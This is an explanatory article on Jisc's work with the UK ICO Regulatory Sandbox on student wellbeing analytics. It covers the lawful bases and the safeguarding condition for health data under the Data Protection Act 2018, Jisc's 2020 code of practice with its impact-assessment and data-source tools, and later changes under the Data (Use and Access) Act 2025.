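# Jisc's student wellbeing analytics project in the UK ICO Regulatory Sandbox

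## Student data, wellbeing and data protection before the project

Jisc is the not-for-profit body that provides digital services to UK universities and colleges. In 2019 and 2020 it worked with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, on using student data to find students who may need wellbeing or mental-health support. The project was part of the ICO's Regulatory Sandbox, a free service in which the regulator advises organisations on new uses of personal data. It dealt with the rules a university would have to follow if it wanted to use a predictive model, but Jisc did not build or test one in the sandbox. The project led to an ICO exit report in June 2020 and a Jisc code of practice with two assessment tools.

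A student who logs into her course website most days and then almost stops partway through term may be ill, have a new job, or have downloaded everything she needs. The project was based on the idea that software could detect such a drop for any student in the university, flag it as a possible sign of depression, and alert someone who could help.

### Jisc and learning analytics

Jisc began as the Joint Information Systems Committee, which supplied networking and specialist information services to post-16 education in the UK. According to *Making a #Stepchange?* (Ahern, 2020), a study of student support and analytics policies at English universities, the higher education funding councils funded Jisc directly until 2012, and government and universities still provide most of its money.

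By 2018 Jisc's services included learning analytics, the use of data about students and their activity to support their learning. Most of the data is a by-product of ordinary study, such as logins to the virtual learning environment (the website that holds course materials), library use, attendance records and entry card swipes. When a student's activity falls well below what staff would expect, the system alerts a personal tutor, who gets in touch. Some systems apply a fixed rule. For example, a dashboard at Nottingham Trent University raised an alert after 14 consecutive days without engagement, according to *Can we tackle the student mental health challenge using data analytics* (FE News, 2019). Others use a statistical model fitted to past students' records to estimate how likely a current student is to fail or leave. UK universities used both kinds of system mainly to reduce dropout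 and underachievement. Jisc's national service went live in August 2018 and had 26 subscribing institutions by March 2019.

Jisc had already published a code of practice for learning analytics, which Sclater (2015) announced in *Code of Practice for Learning Analytics launched* in June 2015. Sclater (2016), in *Developing a Code of Practice for Learning Analytics*, explained that Jisc wrote it because ethical and legal objections were holding the field back. Under Jisc's *Code of practice for learning analytics*, since updated for newer data protection law, a university should name the people responsible for each stage, from collecting the data to contacting the student. It should consult student representatives, explain its data sources and metrics, and have qualified staff validate its algorithms. Students should normally be able to see the labels the system attaches to them. The university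 may hold back an analysis it thinks would harm a student's progress or wellbeing, but must still show students the data about them if they ask. Staff also have to guard against labels that prejudice students, and against students withdrawing from activities because they know someone is monitoring them.

The code's provisions on consent were harder to apply to mental health. Under the code, a university needs a student's consent to collect or use sensitive data such as ethnicity, and normally needs it again before a personal intervention, with exceptions for legal and safeguarding reasons. A service that looked for depression across a whole student body could hardly rely on consent, because it would miss every student who did not agree.

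### The case for looking at wellbeing

Universities UK, which represents the universities, had encouraged institutions in its 2017 #StepChange framework to "align learning analytics to the mental health agenda", so that they could spot changes in behaviour and target support. Jisc then commissioned a report from Martin Hall, a former chair of Jisc whom it presented as an independent expert. *Student wellbeing and mental health* (Hall, 2018) made the main case for this use of analytics in July 2018, and Hall summarised it on the blog of the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank.

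Hall first cited a 2015 survey by the National Union of Students (NUS), in which 78% of students said they had experienced mental health issues in the past year and 33% said they had had suicidal thoughts. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) had found that the number of students disclosing a mental health condition to their university or college had risen fivefold in a decade, with 15,395 UK first-years doing so in 2015/16. It had also found that 94% of universities reported growing demand for counselling. Mathieson (2019), in *Supporting students*, a Guardian article that Jisc paid for, reported 57,305 disclosures in 2016-17 by students across all years of study, nearly six times the number in 2007-08. Grout (2019), who led Jisc's work in this area, also wrote about the strain on specialist services in *Taking the detective work out of supporting mental health and wellbeing*,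 published on HEPI's blog in October 2019.

These figures measure different things. Mathieson's article cites both the NUS's 78% and an NHS estimate that one in six people aged 17 to 19 in England had a mental disorder. Disclosures rise when more students are ill, but also when more of them are willing to say so. HEPI cautioned in *New report calls for universities to start tracking the well-being of their staff* (2019) that conflating mental health with wellbeing helped neither people with low wellbeing nor people with mental ill-health. The evidence that support services were under pressure is fairly strong, but it is much less clear how much illness had increased.

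For analytics, the important figure was the rate of non-disclosure. *Not by degrees*, the IPPR report (Thorley, 2017), found that just under half of students who report a mental health condition choose not to disclose it to their university. In a survey of 37,500 students cited by FE News, 75.6% concealed their symptoms from friends. A service that relies on students asking for help or friends reporting concerns will miss many of these people, whereas the university already holds data on their attendance and logins. The Office for Students used the same IPPR figure in *Mental health analytics* to explain a project at Northumbria University in which Jisc was a partner. But non-disclosure is also a reason for caution, because some of these students have decided that their university should not know, and a system that infers their condition from their logins overrides that decision.

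James Murray's argument, as Mathieson reported it, was largely for combining what university staff already knew about a student, which takes much less guesswork than inferring a student's state of mind from login records. His son Ben, a 19-year-old student at the University of Bristol, killed himself in May 2018. Murray found that separate parts of the university had known that Ben had reported health issues, was missing lectures and was in the process of leaving his course, but nobody had been able to connect these facts.

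Hall proposed alerts about individual students, a shared data system across each university, and anonymised national datasets for research and policy. The alerts depended on digital footprints being "indicators of a person's state of mind", as he put it most plainly in his HEPI post, *Jisc and the mental health crisis in our universities*. The reasoning is that a fall in wellbeing changes a student's behaviour, and that this change shows up in the data. An alert requires the reverse inference, from the data to the student's state of mind, which is doubtful. Hall gave the example of a student who stops engaging because she has taken on more paid work to cover rent and food. He thought she might also need counselling, since money worries cause anxiety, but a tutor could not tell from the missing logins alone which problem she had, or whether she had one.

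He cited evidence that alerts improve retention, but claimed only that the same indicators "could also be relevant" to mental health. According to *Spotting early warning signs of student wellbeing and mental health crisis*, by the software vendor Kortext, Nottingham Trent reported in 2019 that final-year students with mental health conditions were three times more likely than their peers to trigger a no-engagement alert. That ratio does not give the share of alerts that concern a student who is unwell, which a tutor with a list of names would want to know. Ahern found that the data in existing systems lacked the detail and context needed to identify relevant changes in one person's behaviour. She also criticised Hall for concentrating on students with poor marks or low engagement. That focus could miss a perfectionist heading for burnout, who may log in more than anyone else on the course.

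### Early worries about surveillance

Readers objected as soon as Hall's post appeared. David Lewis wrote that "24/7 surveillance" and ill-founded interventions by unqualified staff were likely to make matters worse. Hall largely agreed, replying that under his approach any sign that a student needed intervention would go to a qualified professional, and that informed consent needed more work. Lynne Fisher feared that universities would adopt analytics while cutting experienced support staff. Hall's reply does not address her objection, because referrals only help if there are staff to receive them.

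The NUS told Mathieson that technology might have a role, but that many students would worry about such close monitoring, who could see the data and whether it would be used for other purposes. Murray himself said that universities had to be careful "not to be creepy". Andrew Cormack, Jisc's chief regulatory adviser, wrote for Jisc in February 2019 that "no one asks Big Brother for help". He also compared the algorithm to a friend who reports a concern but has little grasp of context and no empathy.

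This problem is more serious for wellbeing than for most uses of data, because monitoring can harm the wellbeing it is supposed to protect. *Developing a Code of Practice for Using Data in Wellbeing Support* (Cormack and Reeve, 2022) later explained that feeling watched can make students' wellbeing worse, that trust can be lost when the wrong people see the data, and that assessments can become self-fulfilling.

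### The legal terms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 governed the proposal. Both apply to personal data, meaning information about a person who can be identified, either directly or by combining it with other information. A list of logins against student numbers is personal data. It is still personal data if the university scrambles the numbers but keeps the key. Some sandbox participants misunderstood this, according to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox beta review* (2021). The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and it is responsible for that use. In the login example, the controller is the university, even if a supplier runs the software.

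A controller must have a lawful basis for processing personal data, and Article 6 of the GDPR lists six. They include consent, the protection of someone's vital interests (in practice, their life), the performance of a public task, and legitimate interests that the person's own rights do not outweigh. For special category data, which includes health data, the controller must also meet a condition under Article 9. A record of logins is not health data, but a note that a student may be depressed is, even if she has told nobody and the system inferred it from her behaviour. Jisc's *Code of practice for wellbeing and mental health analytics*, which the project later produced, explicitly covers such inferences.

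Purpose limitation restricts the reuse of data. For example, a university that recorded logins to run a course website must check whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one before it searches the logins for signs of depression. If a planned use is likely to put people at high risk, the controller must also carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a documented study of the risks and how to reduce them.

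Cormack set out the difficulty of finding a legal basis in Jisc's *Wellbeing analytics* (May 2019). Consent would reach only the students who gave it, and Jisc wanted a service that could cover all of them. Vital interests would apply only once a student was in grave danger, which is too late for an early warning. Universities also owe students a duty of care under common law, but an early-warning service went considerably beyond what that duty required, so they could not call it necessary on that ground. Cormack therefore worked in reverse, searching the Data Protection Act for a condition that fitted health data and planning to derive the Article 6 basis from it. His best candidate was a paragraph on confidential counselling, which an organisation can use where asking for consent would prejudice the service. Jisc and the ICO later chose a different condition in the sandbox.

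He also wanted algorithms to be tested separately from their live use, under the rules for research, so that testers would not learn who the students were. Jisc was drafting a code along these lines before it entered the sandbox. An early Jisc draft made health professionals responsible for wellbeing analytics and noted that a university must consult the ICO in advance if it cannot reduce a high risk.

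### The ICO sandbox

The ICO had meanwhile been designing a service for problems of this sort. In its September 2018 call for views, the ICO (2018) promised participants advice but no exemption from the law. It received nearly 70 responses, according to Wiggin's summary, *Information Commissioner's Office publishes analysis of initial responses to its regulatory sandbox project*. The campaign group medConfidential (2018) reserved judgement and warned the ICO not to create an "escape route" from data protection law for "fraudsters and charlatans".

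Applications for a trial round, the beta phase, opened on 29 March 2019 and closed on 24 May. Applicants had to show that their product or service used personal data innovatively, had a demonstrable public benefit, and fell in a difficult or "grey area" of data protection law. The ICO received 65 applications, according to its later review, and chose ten. Heathrow Airport wanted to use facial recognition at check-in and boarding, and the Greater London Authority wanted to combine health, social and crime data to reduce violence. WiredGov's *ICO announces first 10 projects for data protection sandbox* (2019) describes Jisc's entry as a code of practice for universities and colleges that wanted to investigate using student activity data in their support services. Jisc could easily show that its project fell in a grey area, because Cormack had published a description of that area on 3 May, three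 weeks before applications closed.

*ICO opens beta phase of privacy regulatory sandbox* (Inside Global Tech, 2019) describes two assurances for sandbox participants. On entry, they received "comfort from enforcement", meaning the ICO would not take immediate action if developing the product in the sandbox led to an inadvertent breach of the law. On leaving, they could request a "statement of regulatory comfort", in which the ICO would state that it had seen no indication that the product would break data protection law.

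Neither assurance amounted to approval. Under the current version of the ICO's guide *What will happen if our application to the Sandbox is successful*, the first assurance depends on continued cooperation. Participants must still report a serious data breach within 72 hours and may not market anything as "ICO-approved". According to the ICO's *What will be included in our bespoke Sandbox plan*, the exit statement applies only to the product as it stood in the sandbox and to the information the ICO had seen, and the ICO can revoke it.

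The protection was even narrower for Jisc, because it was bringing the regulator a draft code and had no live system that might accidentally breach the law. The universities that might later run such a system were the controllers, and they were not in the sandbox. Each would still have to justify its own use of its students' data, whatever comfort the regulator gave Jisc.

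## What Jisc and the regulator concluded about the law, 2019 to 2020

Jisc and the ICO concluded that a university could probably justify wellbeing analytics (the use of student data to decide who may need wellbeing or mental-health support) without asking for consent, but that each university would have to justify its own use. They concluded that the lawful basis would be public task or legitimate interests, and that the condition for using health data would be safeguarding people at risk. The hardest part to justify is the claim that adult students, as a group, cannot protect themselves.

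### The work in the sandbox

Jisc and the sandbox team met in Bristol on 18 July 2019 to decide what the project would cover, according to the ICO's exit report on Jisc, *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2020). On 10 September they discussed the lawful basis and the condition for processing health data with other ICO staff, and on 12 September they signed off the plan. Cormack later announced in *Wellbeing Analytics Code of Practice* (2020) that Jisc had finished its sandbox work and opened a public consultation on the code. Jisc had a final text by 2 June 2020, the ICO issued the exit report that month, and Jisc launched the code in August.

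Under the plan, Jisc had to identify the data universities could use, produce evidence that the analytics were necessary, and make sure its code dealt with the main data protection problems, such as choosing a lawful basis and handling data about under-18s.

Jisc met the objective on data only in an altered form. The ICO encouraged it to list every suggested source, and these included delays in student loan payments, information from accommodation providers and family background. Jisc and the ICO then decided that a single approved list would not work, because universities hold the same data for different reasons. One may record family background for statistics and another to give extra support to students from under-represented groups. Jisc instead wrote questions for each university to answer about each source, and these questions became one of the code's two tools. This was sensible, but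 it means the ICO never ruled on whether a university may use particular sources, such as loan data.

Jisc did not complete the planned research on whether the interventions were "strictly necessary", which was to weigh invasive analytics against the harm they might prevent. The ICO attributed this to Covid-19. It cited Hall's report, which Jisc had commissioned separately from the sandbox, and Jisc's discussions with partners in the Office for Students project and with AMOSSHE, the student services organisation. A further use for the data, in triage and support, had come out of those discussions. A mental health professional on Jisc's staff had checked the code's recommendations, but Jisc was still trying to recruit a group of outside experts.

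Hall had argued that signs of disengagement could be relevant to mental health, but Jisc had not shown that alerts would reduce harm, or that a less intrusive service would be less effective. This is a serious gap, because every legal ground that Jisc and the regulator considered requires the processing to be necessary.

The ICO expressly described only the objective on data protection problems as achieved. Its staff helped Jisc check the code against each data protection principle and write a DPIA template, which partners in the Office for Students project tried out informally.

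The ICO wrote that it had learned how organisations might "theoretically" use wellbeing analytics, but it did not conclude that such use would comply with the law. It gave some other sandbox participants more assurance. According to its 2021 review, it told FutureFlow, whose platform tracks financial crime, that the company's processing appeared unlikely to breach the law, and it reached a similar view on road safety research by Tonic Analytics. Unlike Jisc, both companies had data processing for the regulator to examine.

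### Choosing a lawful basis

The ICO and Jisc agreed on two possible lawful bases under Article 6, public task and legitimate interests. A public task is one an organisation carries out in the public interest or in exercising its official authority, and it must have a clear basis in law.

The ICO regards universities as likely to be public authorities, which may use legitimate interests only for something other than their public tasks. A university therefore has to look for a public task first. The ICO suggested the duty of care to protect students' wellbeing. A university that cannot find a legal source for such a task can consider legitimate interests, because universities are also private institutions that do some things in a private capacity. Which activities are public and which are private depends on each university's constitution, such as its charter.

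This conflicts with Cormack's view, in his May 2019 post for Jisc, that the duty of care did not cover an early-warning service, "at least at present". If he was right, a university would need to find a wider welfare function in its charter or rely on legitimate interests instead. The ICO did not resolve the point, and acknowledged in its exit statement that universities "do not always have a clear basis in law" for relying on public task. Legitimate interests looks safer for a university in that position, but the university then has to make the awkward argument that this kind of care for its students is not one of its public tasks.

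A university that relies on legitimate interests must write an assessment that identifies the interest, shows that the processing is necessary to achieve it, and balances it against the individual's interests, rights and freedoms. The ICO's examples of suitable interests were students completing their studies or getting treatment, sparing friends and family the trauma of a crisis, and reducing the burden on public health services. Such interests are easy to identify, but the balancing is harder because the system intrudes on every student to help only some of them. The university must also tell students which interests it relies on.

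### The condition for health data

The ICO reasoned that a university looking for wellbeing problems would inevitably receive, or at least infer, information about individuals' mental health. The university would therefore be processing special category data and would need a condition under Article 9. A score that suggests no problem is arguably health data too, in which case the university needs a condition for everyone it scores, not just those it flags.

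Jisc and the ICO considered the condition for preventive medicine in paragraph 2 of Schedule 1 to the *Data Protection Act 2018*. The condition applies only if a professional with a duty of secrecy is responsible for the processing. The ICO thought a suitable medical professional would not usually be in charge of a university's analytics, and set the condition aside.

They preferred the safeguarding condition in paragraph 18, one of the "substantial public interest" conditions under Article 9(2)(g). The ICO did not explain in the exit report why this was better than paragraph 17, the confidential counselling condition that Cormack had favoured. Judging by the wording, the reason may be that paragraph 17 covers processing necessary to provide a counselling or support service, and a university can counsel the students who come to it without searching everyone else's logins. Paragraph 18 covers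 processing necessary to protect people's wellbeing, which fits an early-warning system much better. However, paragraph 18 applies to adults only if they are at risk, a requirement that paragraph 17 does not have.

Under paragraph 18, as enacted in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, a university must meet all of these tests:

- The processing is necessary to protect an individual from neglect or from physical, mental or emotional harm, or to protect the individual's physical, mental or emotional wellbeing.
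- The individual is under 18, or is an adult at risk.
- The university acts without consent because the person cannot give it, because the university cannot reasonably be expected to obtain it, or because asking would prejudice the protection.
- The processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

An adult is "at risk" if the university has reasonable cause to suspect that they need care and support, are experiencing or at risk of neglect or harm, and cannot protect themselves because of those needs.

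The ICO listed four things that each university must demonstrate:

- The processing is necessary and proportionate.
- Students as a group are at risk.
- Obtaining consent is impossible or would be unreasonable.
- The objective is one of substantial public interest.

The *Data Protection Act 2018* also requires the university to have an "appropriate policy document", which explains how the university complies with the data protection principles and roughly how long it will keep the data. The university must review the document, show it to the ICO on request and keep it until six months after the processing ends.

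The argument for doing without consent is that the students in most trouble may be the least likely to answer a request for it. Paragraph 18 has no exception for a student who has refused, so on its wording alone a university could still analyse that student's data. By contrast, a charity that supports people with a medical condition cannot rely on paragraph 16 if it knows that the person is withholding consent. In the published code, Jisc advised against using paragraph 18 to override a refusal and suggested that universities treat any objection as a simple opt-out.

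### Whether students are "at risk"

The ICO agreed "in principle" that students as a group could be at risk. It said it was likely to accept the argument, but that each university still had to prove the risk and record how it reached its decision. The exit report contains no evidence for the claim.

Under paragraph 18(4) of the statute, protecting an individual includes protecting "a type of individual", so a university need not have a particular person in mind. But this provision applies to the purpose of the processing. The definition of "at risk" still refers to an individual who has needs for care and support and cannot protect himself or herself because of them. If a type of individual can meet that definition, its members presumably must have such needs in general.

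Students do not obviously fit this definition. The surveys behind Hall's case suggest that many are at risk of emotional harm, but a high rate of mental health problems does not show that students in general need care and support, let alone that they cannot protect themselves. Most can see a doctor or use the university's counselling service, and growing demand for counselling suggests that many do. The figures on non-disclosure do not settle the matter either, because a student who hides her depression from the university may be too ill to seek help or may be getting it elsewhere.

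A university might argue instead that only the students it flags have to be at risk, and that the alert itself gives reasonable cause to suspect that they are. But if unflagged students' scores are also health data, the university would be processing those scores without reasonable cause. The argument also depends on alerts being right often enough, and there was no model in the sandbox to test.

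None of this affects under-18s, who qualify without any test of risk. A further education college with many 16- and 17-year-olds can therefore use the condition much more easily than a university. For adults, the claim about the whole student body looks weak on the wording of the statute. A university that relied on it would depend heavily on the ICO's agreement in principle, which would not bind a court.

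### How the condition changed between drafts

Jisc's documents and the exit report name different conditions for using health data without consent.

| Document | Conditions named |
|---|---|
| Jisc's early draft (version 0.11) | Confidential counselling or preventive medicine |
| ICO's exit report, June 2020 | Safeguarding, with preventive medicine considered and set aside |
| Jisc's published code, August 2020 | Preventive medicine and safeguarding |

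Preventive medicine stayed in the code after the ICO had found it unlikely to apply. Cormack had explained the approach in Jisc's *Draft Wellbeing Analytics Code of Practice* in July 2019. The draft included "the maximum safeguards from all legal bases" that seemed likely to apply, so its recommendations would change little if some of those bases later proved unsuitable.

This is a good way to protect students, but it makes the code confusing about which legal condition a university should use. The code groups preventive medicine with safeguarding as a substantial public interest, whereas the Act covers it under a separate condition for health purposes, which has different requirements.

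The ICO rejected the preventive medicine condition because it assumed that health professionals would not usually be in charge of the system, but Jisc recommends in the code that they should be. A university that follows this advice might be able to use the condition, in which case it would not have to show that its adult students are at risk. It would still have to show that searching their data is necessary for preventive medicine and that the health professional is actually responsible for the system. The ICO did not discuss this possibility in the exit report.

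### One university's decision from start to finish

Suppose a university wants to combine data on course logins, attendance and late rent payments in its halls, and to alert its wellbeing team when a student's pattern changes sharply.

The university first lists why it holds each type of data. It already uses logins and attendance to support individual students, so wellbeing support is probably a compatible purpose. It leaves out rent records because it collects them to run the halls, and students would not expect it to search those records for signs of depression.

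The university then looks for a lawful basis. Its lawyers find a power in the charter to provide for students' welfare, but doubt that this power makes it necessary to monitor every student. The university decides that the service falls outside its public tasks and writes a legitimate interests assessment. It compares the system with asking tutors to report students who stop attending, and finds that tutors on large courses miss many of them. To reduce the intrusion, it lets only the wellbeing team see the alerts and deletes them at the end of each term.

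Since the alerts are inferences about mental health, the university also needs an Article 9 condition. It can't use the preventive medicine condition because an administrator runs the system, so it turns to the safeguarding condition. Its few 17-year-old students qualify automatically. For the adults, it gathers wellbeing surveys and past cases in which students came to harm without asking for help. These are evidence that many students are at risk of harm, but not that most of them cannot protect themselves.

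The university could narrow the service to students who have returned from medical leave after a mental health crisis. It would have much better grounds for suspecting that they need care and support. But it already knows who these students are and could easily ask for their consent, so acting without it would be hard to justify. The narrower service would probably have to be voluntary.

If the university keeps the service universal, it has to rely on the ICO's acceptance in principle. It records its evidence that students are at risk, its reasons for not seeking consent and the public interest it serves. It writes the policy document and completes a data protection impact assessment, and if a high risk remains, it consults the ICO before going ahead. Before it starts, it tells students what data it will use, and it stops analysing the data of anyone who objects.

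### The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

Parliament has since changed parts of this law through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Its sections on lawful basis and purpose limitation, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026, amend the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that the UK kept after leaving the EU. They do not alter the safeguarding condition for health data in paragraph 18 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. At the end of May 2026, the text of that paragraph was the same as in 2018.

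The Act adds a lawful basis called recognised legitimate interest. The ICO's March 2026 guidance, *Recognised legitimate interest*, describes it as covering "pre-approved purposes", including safeguarding. An organisation with one of these purposes does not have to balance it against the individual's interests, but must still show that the processing is necessary.

This does little for universities. Under Article 6 of the amended UK GDPR, in the chapter *Principles*, public authorities cannot use the new basis or ordinary legitimate interests to perform their public tasks. A university acting outside those tasks could use the new basis, but only to safeguard a "vulnerable individual", which for adults has the same three-part definition as "at risk" in paragraph 18. The university would avoid the balancing test but would need to prove the weakest point in its case under Article 6 as well as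 Article 9.

The ICO's guidance on this purpose, *Safeguarding condition*, confirms that adults do not qualify automatically and that organisations should document why an adult qualifies. Safeguarding can also cover a group with a common characteristic, such as a serious health condition or care needs, but being a student is a much broader characteristic than either.

The Act also rewords the public task basis, which now covers processing necessary for a task "of the controller" in the public interest. A university therefore has to point to one of its own functions, and apparently could not rely on the NHS's responsibility for mental health.

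The rules on purpose compatibility are now in a new Article 8A. A university must consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, whether the data is sensitive, the possible consequences for students and the safeguards. Some new purposes are automatically compatible, including scientific research that follows the required safeguards and the purposes listed in Annex 2. A university should check that list before it works through the factors. Research is not automatically compatible if the university collected the data by consent, so a university that asked students to agree to a wellbeing survey would usually need fresh consent before using their answers to develop a predictive model. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also makes clear that a university still needs a lawful basis for the new use, even if the purpose is compatible.

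According to Goudie (2026), in *Data Protection and Privacy*, the Act's rules on automated decision-making have also applied since 5 February 2026. These rules concern significant decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. They should have little effect on a service in which software flags a student and a trained member of staff decides whether to call her. They could matter for triage if a university let software decide who got a counselling appointment without anyone checking the results.

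## The 2020 code of practice and its two assessment tools

Jisc wrote the wellbeing code as a procedure that a university could follow from the first idea for a system to the review of its results. Cormack opened the consultation on 7 April 2020 with a nearly final draft and both assessment tools. The deadline in the notice was the end of April, so universities had about three weeks to respond while they were moving their teaching online. Jisc announced the finished code in July in a press release, *New code of practice helps universities and colleges support wellbeing* (2020), and Cormack's launch post followed on 11 August.

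The code has no statutory force. The ICO noted in its exit report that "code of practice" is a common term in education and that Jisc's document is not an official ICO code. But much of it restates binding law, such as the duty to carry out a DPIA. Other parts, including a simple opt-out for students who object, are Jisc's advice, and a university could ignore them without necessarily breaking the law.

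### When the code applies

Jisc describes three routes for using student data. A wellbeing app that students choose to install can rely on consent, if they expressly agree to each use of their health data. A student who reports a condition to get extra time in exams has not agreed to its use in a wellbeing assessment, so the university must offer a separate choice. A service for all students, or for everyone in a group, cannot rely on consent and instead follows the safeguards for preventive medicine and for protecting people at risk. The research provisions may fit best for building and testing a statistical model on historic data.

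Many universities would start from a learning analytics system they already had. The stricter wellbeing code applies from the point where the aim becomes to find possible health problems rather than academic ones. Jisc gives four cases:

- If the university collects extra data for wellbeing purposes, the code applies from the decision to collect it.
- If the university uses a different algorithm for wellbeing, the code applies from the decision to use it.
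- If the university tells tutors that a certain pattern of learning problems may call for a wellbeing discussion, the code applies from the decision to give that instruction.
- If a tutor suggests in an ordinary tutorial that a student seek other help, the code does not apply.

The last two cases differ because an instruction to tutors applies an inference about health to every student who fits the pattern, while a tutor's own suggestion is based on talking to one student. The distinction is sensible, even though both cases could involve the same tutor, the same data and much the same conversation, but it is easy to get around. Tutors may come to read a low-engagement alert as a sign of depression without being told to, and a university that never puts the instruction in writing can continue under the learning analytics code.

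### What the code adds for wellbeing

The wellbeing code has the same seven headings as the learning analytics code and adds to each of them.

| Heading | Main additions for wellbeing |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | Health professionals oversee the system, and the university completes a DPIA. |
| Transparency and consent | The university tells students which data it will use, checks that each source has a plausible link to wellbeing, and considers letting anyone opt out. |
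| Privacy | Medical standards of confidentiality apply, with tight limits on sharing data outside the university. |
| Validity | The university keeps testing apart from live use, checks for bias, and weighs false alarms against missed cases. |
| Access | Before showing a student her health data, the university consults a health professional on whether seeing it could cause serious harm. |
| Positive interventions | Support is ready before launch, and the university considers which contacts belong in a medical setting. |
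| Stewardship | Data protection officers and health professionals regularly review the assessments and policies. |

In *My Algorithmic "Friend"*, a Jisc post about the early draft, Cormack called oversight by health professionals "probably the most important point". He noted that looking for signs of illness in data resembles medical diagnosis, which is regulated. Under the published code, a health professional is responsible for the policies and processes, while trained tutors and other staff can run the system day to day. For example, a head of counselling might approve the signals that trigger an alert and decide what a tutor may say to the student.

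The code's main safeguard depends on a health professional being in charge, which the ICO thought would be unusual at universities. The professional would also need to understand the model's error rates well enough to reject a bad model, and most counsellors are not trained to do this.

When a student objects to processing that does not rely on consent, the law requires the university only to consider whether her circumstances put her at higher risk. Jisc suggests excluding her data from both the system's development and its live use, because it sees little benefit to anyone in analysing a student's wellbeing against her wishes.

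An opt-out fits the argument for acting without consent quite well, because students who are too unwell to answer emails stay in the system and those who object strongly can leave. But it protects only students who know about the analysis, and some of those who leave will be the ones who most wanted to hide an illness. Jisc also suggests that universities reflect on why a student refused support. That is useful if it improves the service, but a university that treated the refusal as a warning sign would defeat the purpose of the opt-out.

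Jisc accepts that any predictive system will make mistakes and tells universities to balance false alarms against missed cases, but sets no acceptable rate for either. If 500 of a university's 10,000 students need support, a sensitive setting that detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would produce 400 correct alerts and 950 false ones. A stricter setting that detects 60% and wrongly flags 3% would produce 300 correct alerts and 285 false ones. The sensitive setting would find 100 more students in need but raise 665 more false alarms, nearly seven for each extra student found.

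Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an alert leads to. Seven unnecessary emails about the counselling service do little harm, but unexpected calls about a student's mental health could do a lot. Jisc therefore advises universities to review what went wrong when a student is flagged by mistake, and to consider whether that student now needs support too.

The legal case for contacting students rests on helping them, so a university must ensure that adequate services are available for students who may need them after an alert. In the example above, the sensitive setting produces 1,350 alerts and the stricter one 585. If the wellbeing team can handle only 600, the number of students the university misses will depend largely on the team's staffing.

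This partly answers Fisher's fear that universities would buy analytics while cutting support staff, but Jisc leaves the level of provision to each university and does not define "adequate". Cormack and Keane later suggested in *Improving HE student wellbeing services with good data governance* that contacting students early could reduce staff workload. It might eventually do so if early help prevents crises, but a new alert system adds work at first.

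### Building, running and reviewing a model

Jisc separates three uses of personal data: developing a model, using it to identify students who may need help, and reviewing whether the help worked. The ICO said Jisc learned through the sandbox how to assess research and live operation as separate sets of processing. Jisc's early draft already separated testing from contacting students, but it did not cover review or specify what data each stage needed.

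Development needs the widest range of data. A team might take several years of past students' records, including finance and housing, and test which of them help to predict low wellbeing. It should use synthetic, anonymous or pseudonymous data wherever possible, and the testers must not be able to identify anyone. The live system has to identify students so that staff can contact them, but it should use only the sources whose inclusion is justified. Jisc gives several reasons for dropping a source: it adds little to the alerts, it carries too much risk, the university cannot ensure its accuracy, or students could not properly exercise their rights over it. Reviewing the system requires wider data again, including what happened to students whom nobody contacted.

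In Jisc's *Wellbeing analytics legal explorations* (2019), Cormack gave the legal reason for the split. A counselling service may use health data only where this is necessary to provide the service, and it is debatable whether testing a model meets that standard. Research provisions can cover testing, but they exist for producing general knowledge. As enacted, the Data Protection Act 2018 excluded from these provisions any processing done to make decisions about a particular person, except in approved medical research. Phoning a student because of her score involves such a decision, so the university needs a separate legal justification for the live system, even if it built the model properly.

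Because of this separation, a researcher who finds an alarming answer in a pseudonymous survey file should not be able to find out who wrote it. Before asking students about suicidal thoughts, a university therefore needs to decide whether anyone will respond to the answers, and tell students what to expect.

A university building a model from historic data may also have years of login records but no measure of the wellbeing it wants to predict. The Office for Students explained that a model of dropout can learn from records of who left, but universities do not systematically record students' wellbeing. The Northumbria project therefore asked students from the start how they were feeling. The research route makes it easier to reuse old data, but a university will usually have to collect new data as well.

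### Annex A: the impact assessment

Annex A is a template for the DPIA. A university should start filling it in at the beginning of a major project and use it again before making a significant change. Step four covers the possible legal grounds, including when consent is suitable. A university relying on legitimate interests can record its assessment of them in the same document. The ICO helped Jisc include risks and mitigations specific to wellbeing analytics, so universities would not have to start from a generic form.

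The code itself pairs several risks with measures to reduce them:

- To stop test data from reaching staff who contact students, the university separates the two processes and uses pseudonyms or anonymous data.
- To avoid alerts based on wrong data, it builds in checks and lets students correct errors, but does not rely on students to find them all.
- To avoid making a student's condition worse, it uses trained staff and considers whether the conversation should take place in a medical setting.
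- To keep health information from spreading, it restricts access and sets a date or event after which it deletes or anonymises the data.

For each risk, the university has to judge how much remains after these measures. If a high risk remains, it should reconsider the project before taking it to the ICO. Otherwise, the university is largely left to check its own assessment. Jisc suggests publishing the assessment, which would at least let students and outside experts challenge it.

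### Annex B: where the data came from

Annex B helps a university decide whether it may use a data source and what it must tell students. The ICO suggested starting from the record of processing activities, a list of data uses that organisations must already keep. For each source, the university answers questions about why the data was originally collected and how it will notify students. It can then draw a heat map, a colour-coded chart of how difficult each source would be to include.

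Under the code, a university must be able to explain a plausible connection between a variable and wellbeing, not just show a correlation. For example, Peck reports in *A core data specification for student analytics*, a briefing produced with Jisc, that an enrolment question about whether a student was the first in their family to attend university provided one of the 20 best predictors of wellbeing among nearly 800 variables in Northumbria's model. Peck explains that the answer may indicate social deprivation.

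Suppose a university asks the question only for statistical reports. Using the answers to decide which students to contact is a very different purpose, and probably incompatible with the first. The university would have to change its privacy notice first and then use only answers it collects afterwards. If it asks the question only at enrolment, the live system would have no usable answers from students already on their courses. The university could still use the old answers to test whether the question is useful, if it follows the research safeguards. The heat map would show this source as difficult.

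A second university already uses the same answer to offer mentoring to first-generation students. Wellbeing support is much closer to that purpose, so it is more likely to be compatible. The university still has to tell students about the new use before it starts, check that the answers are accurate, and give students a way to correct them or object. Some students who welcomed the mentoring may still dislike having their parents' education raise their wellbeing risk score. The source would appear easier to use on the heat map, but the university would also need to check whether the model was unfairly singling these students out.

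Data from outside organisations is harder to use because the university may have no control over what students were told when they gave it. The university must inform the students before using the data and within a month of receiving it.

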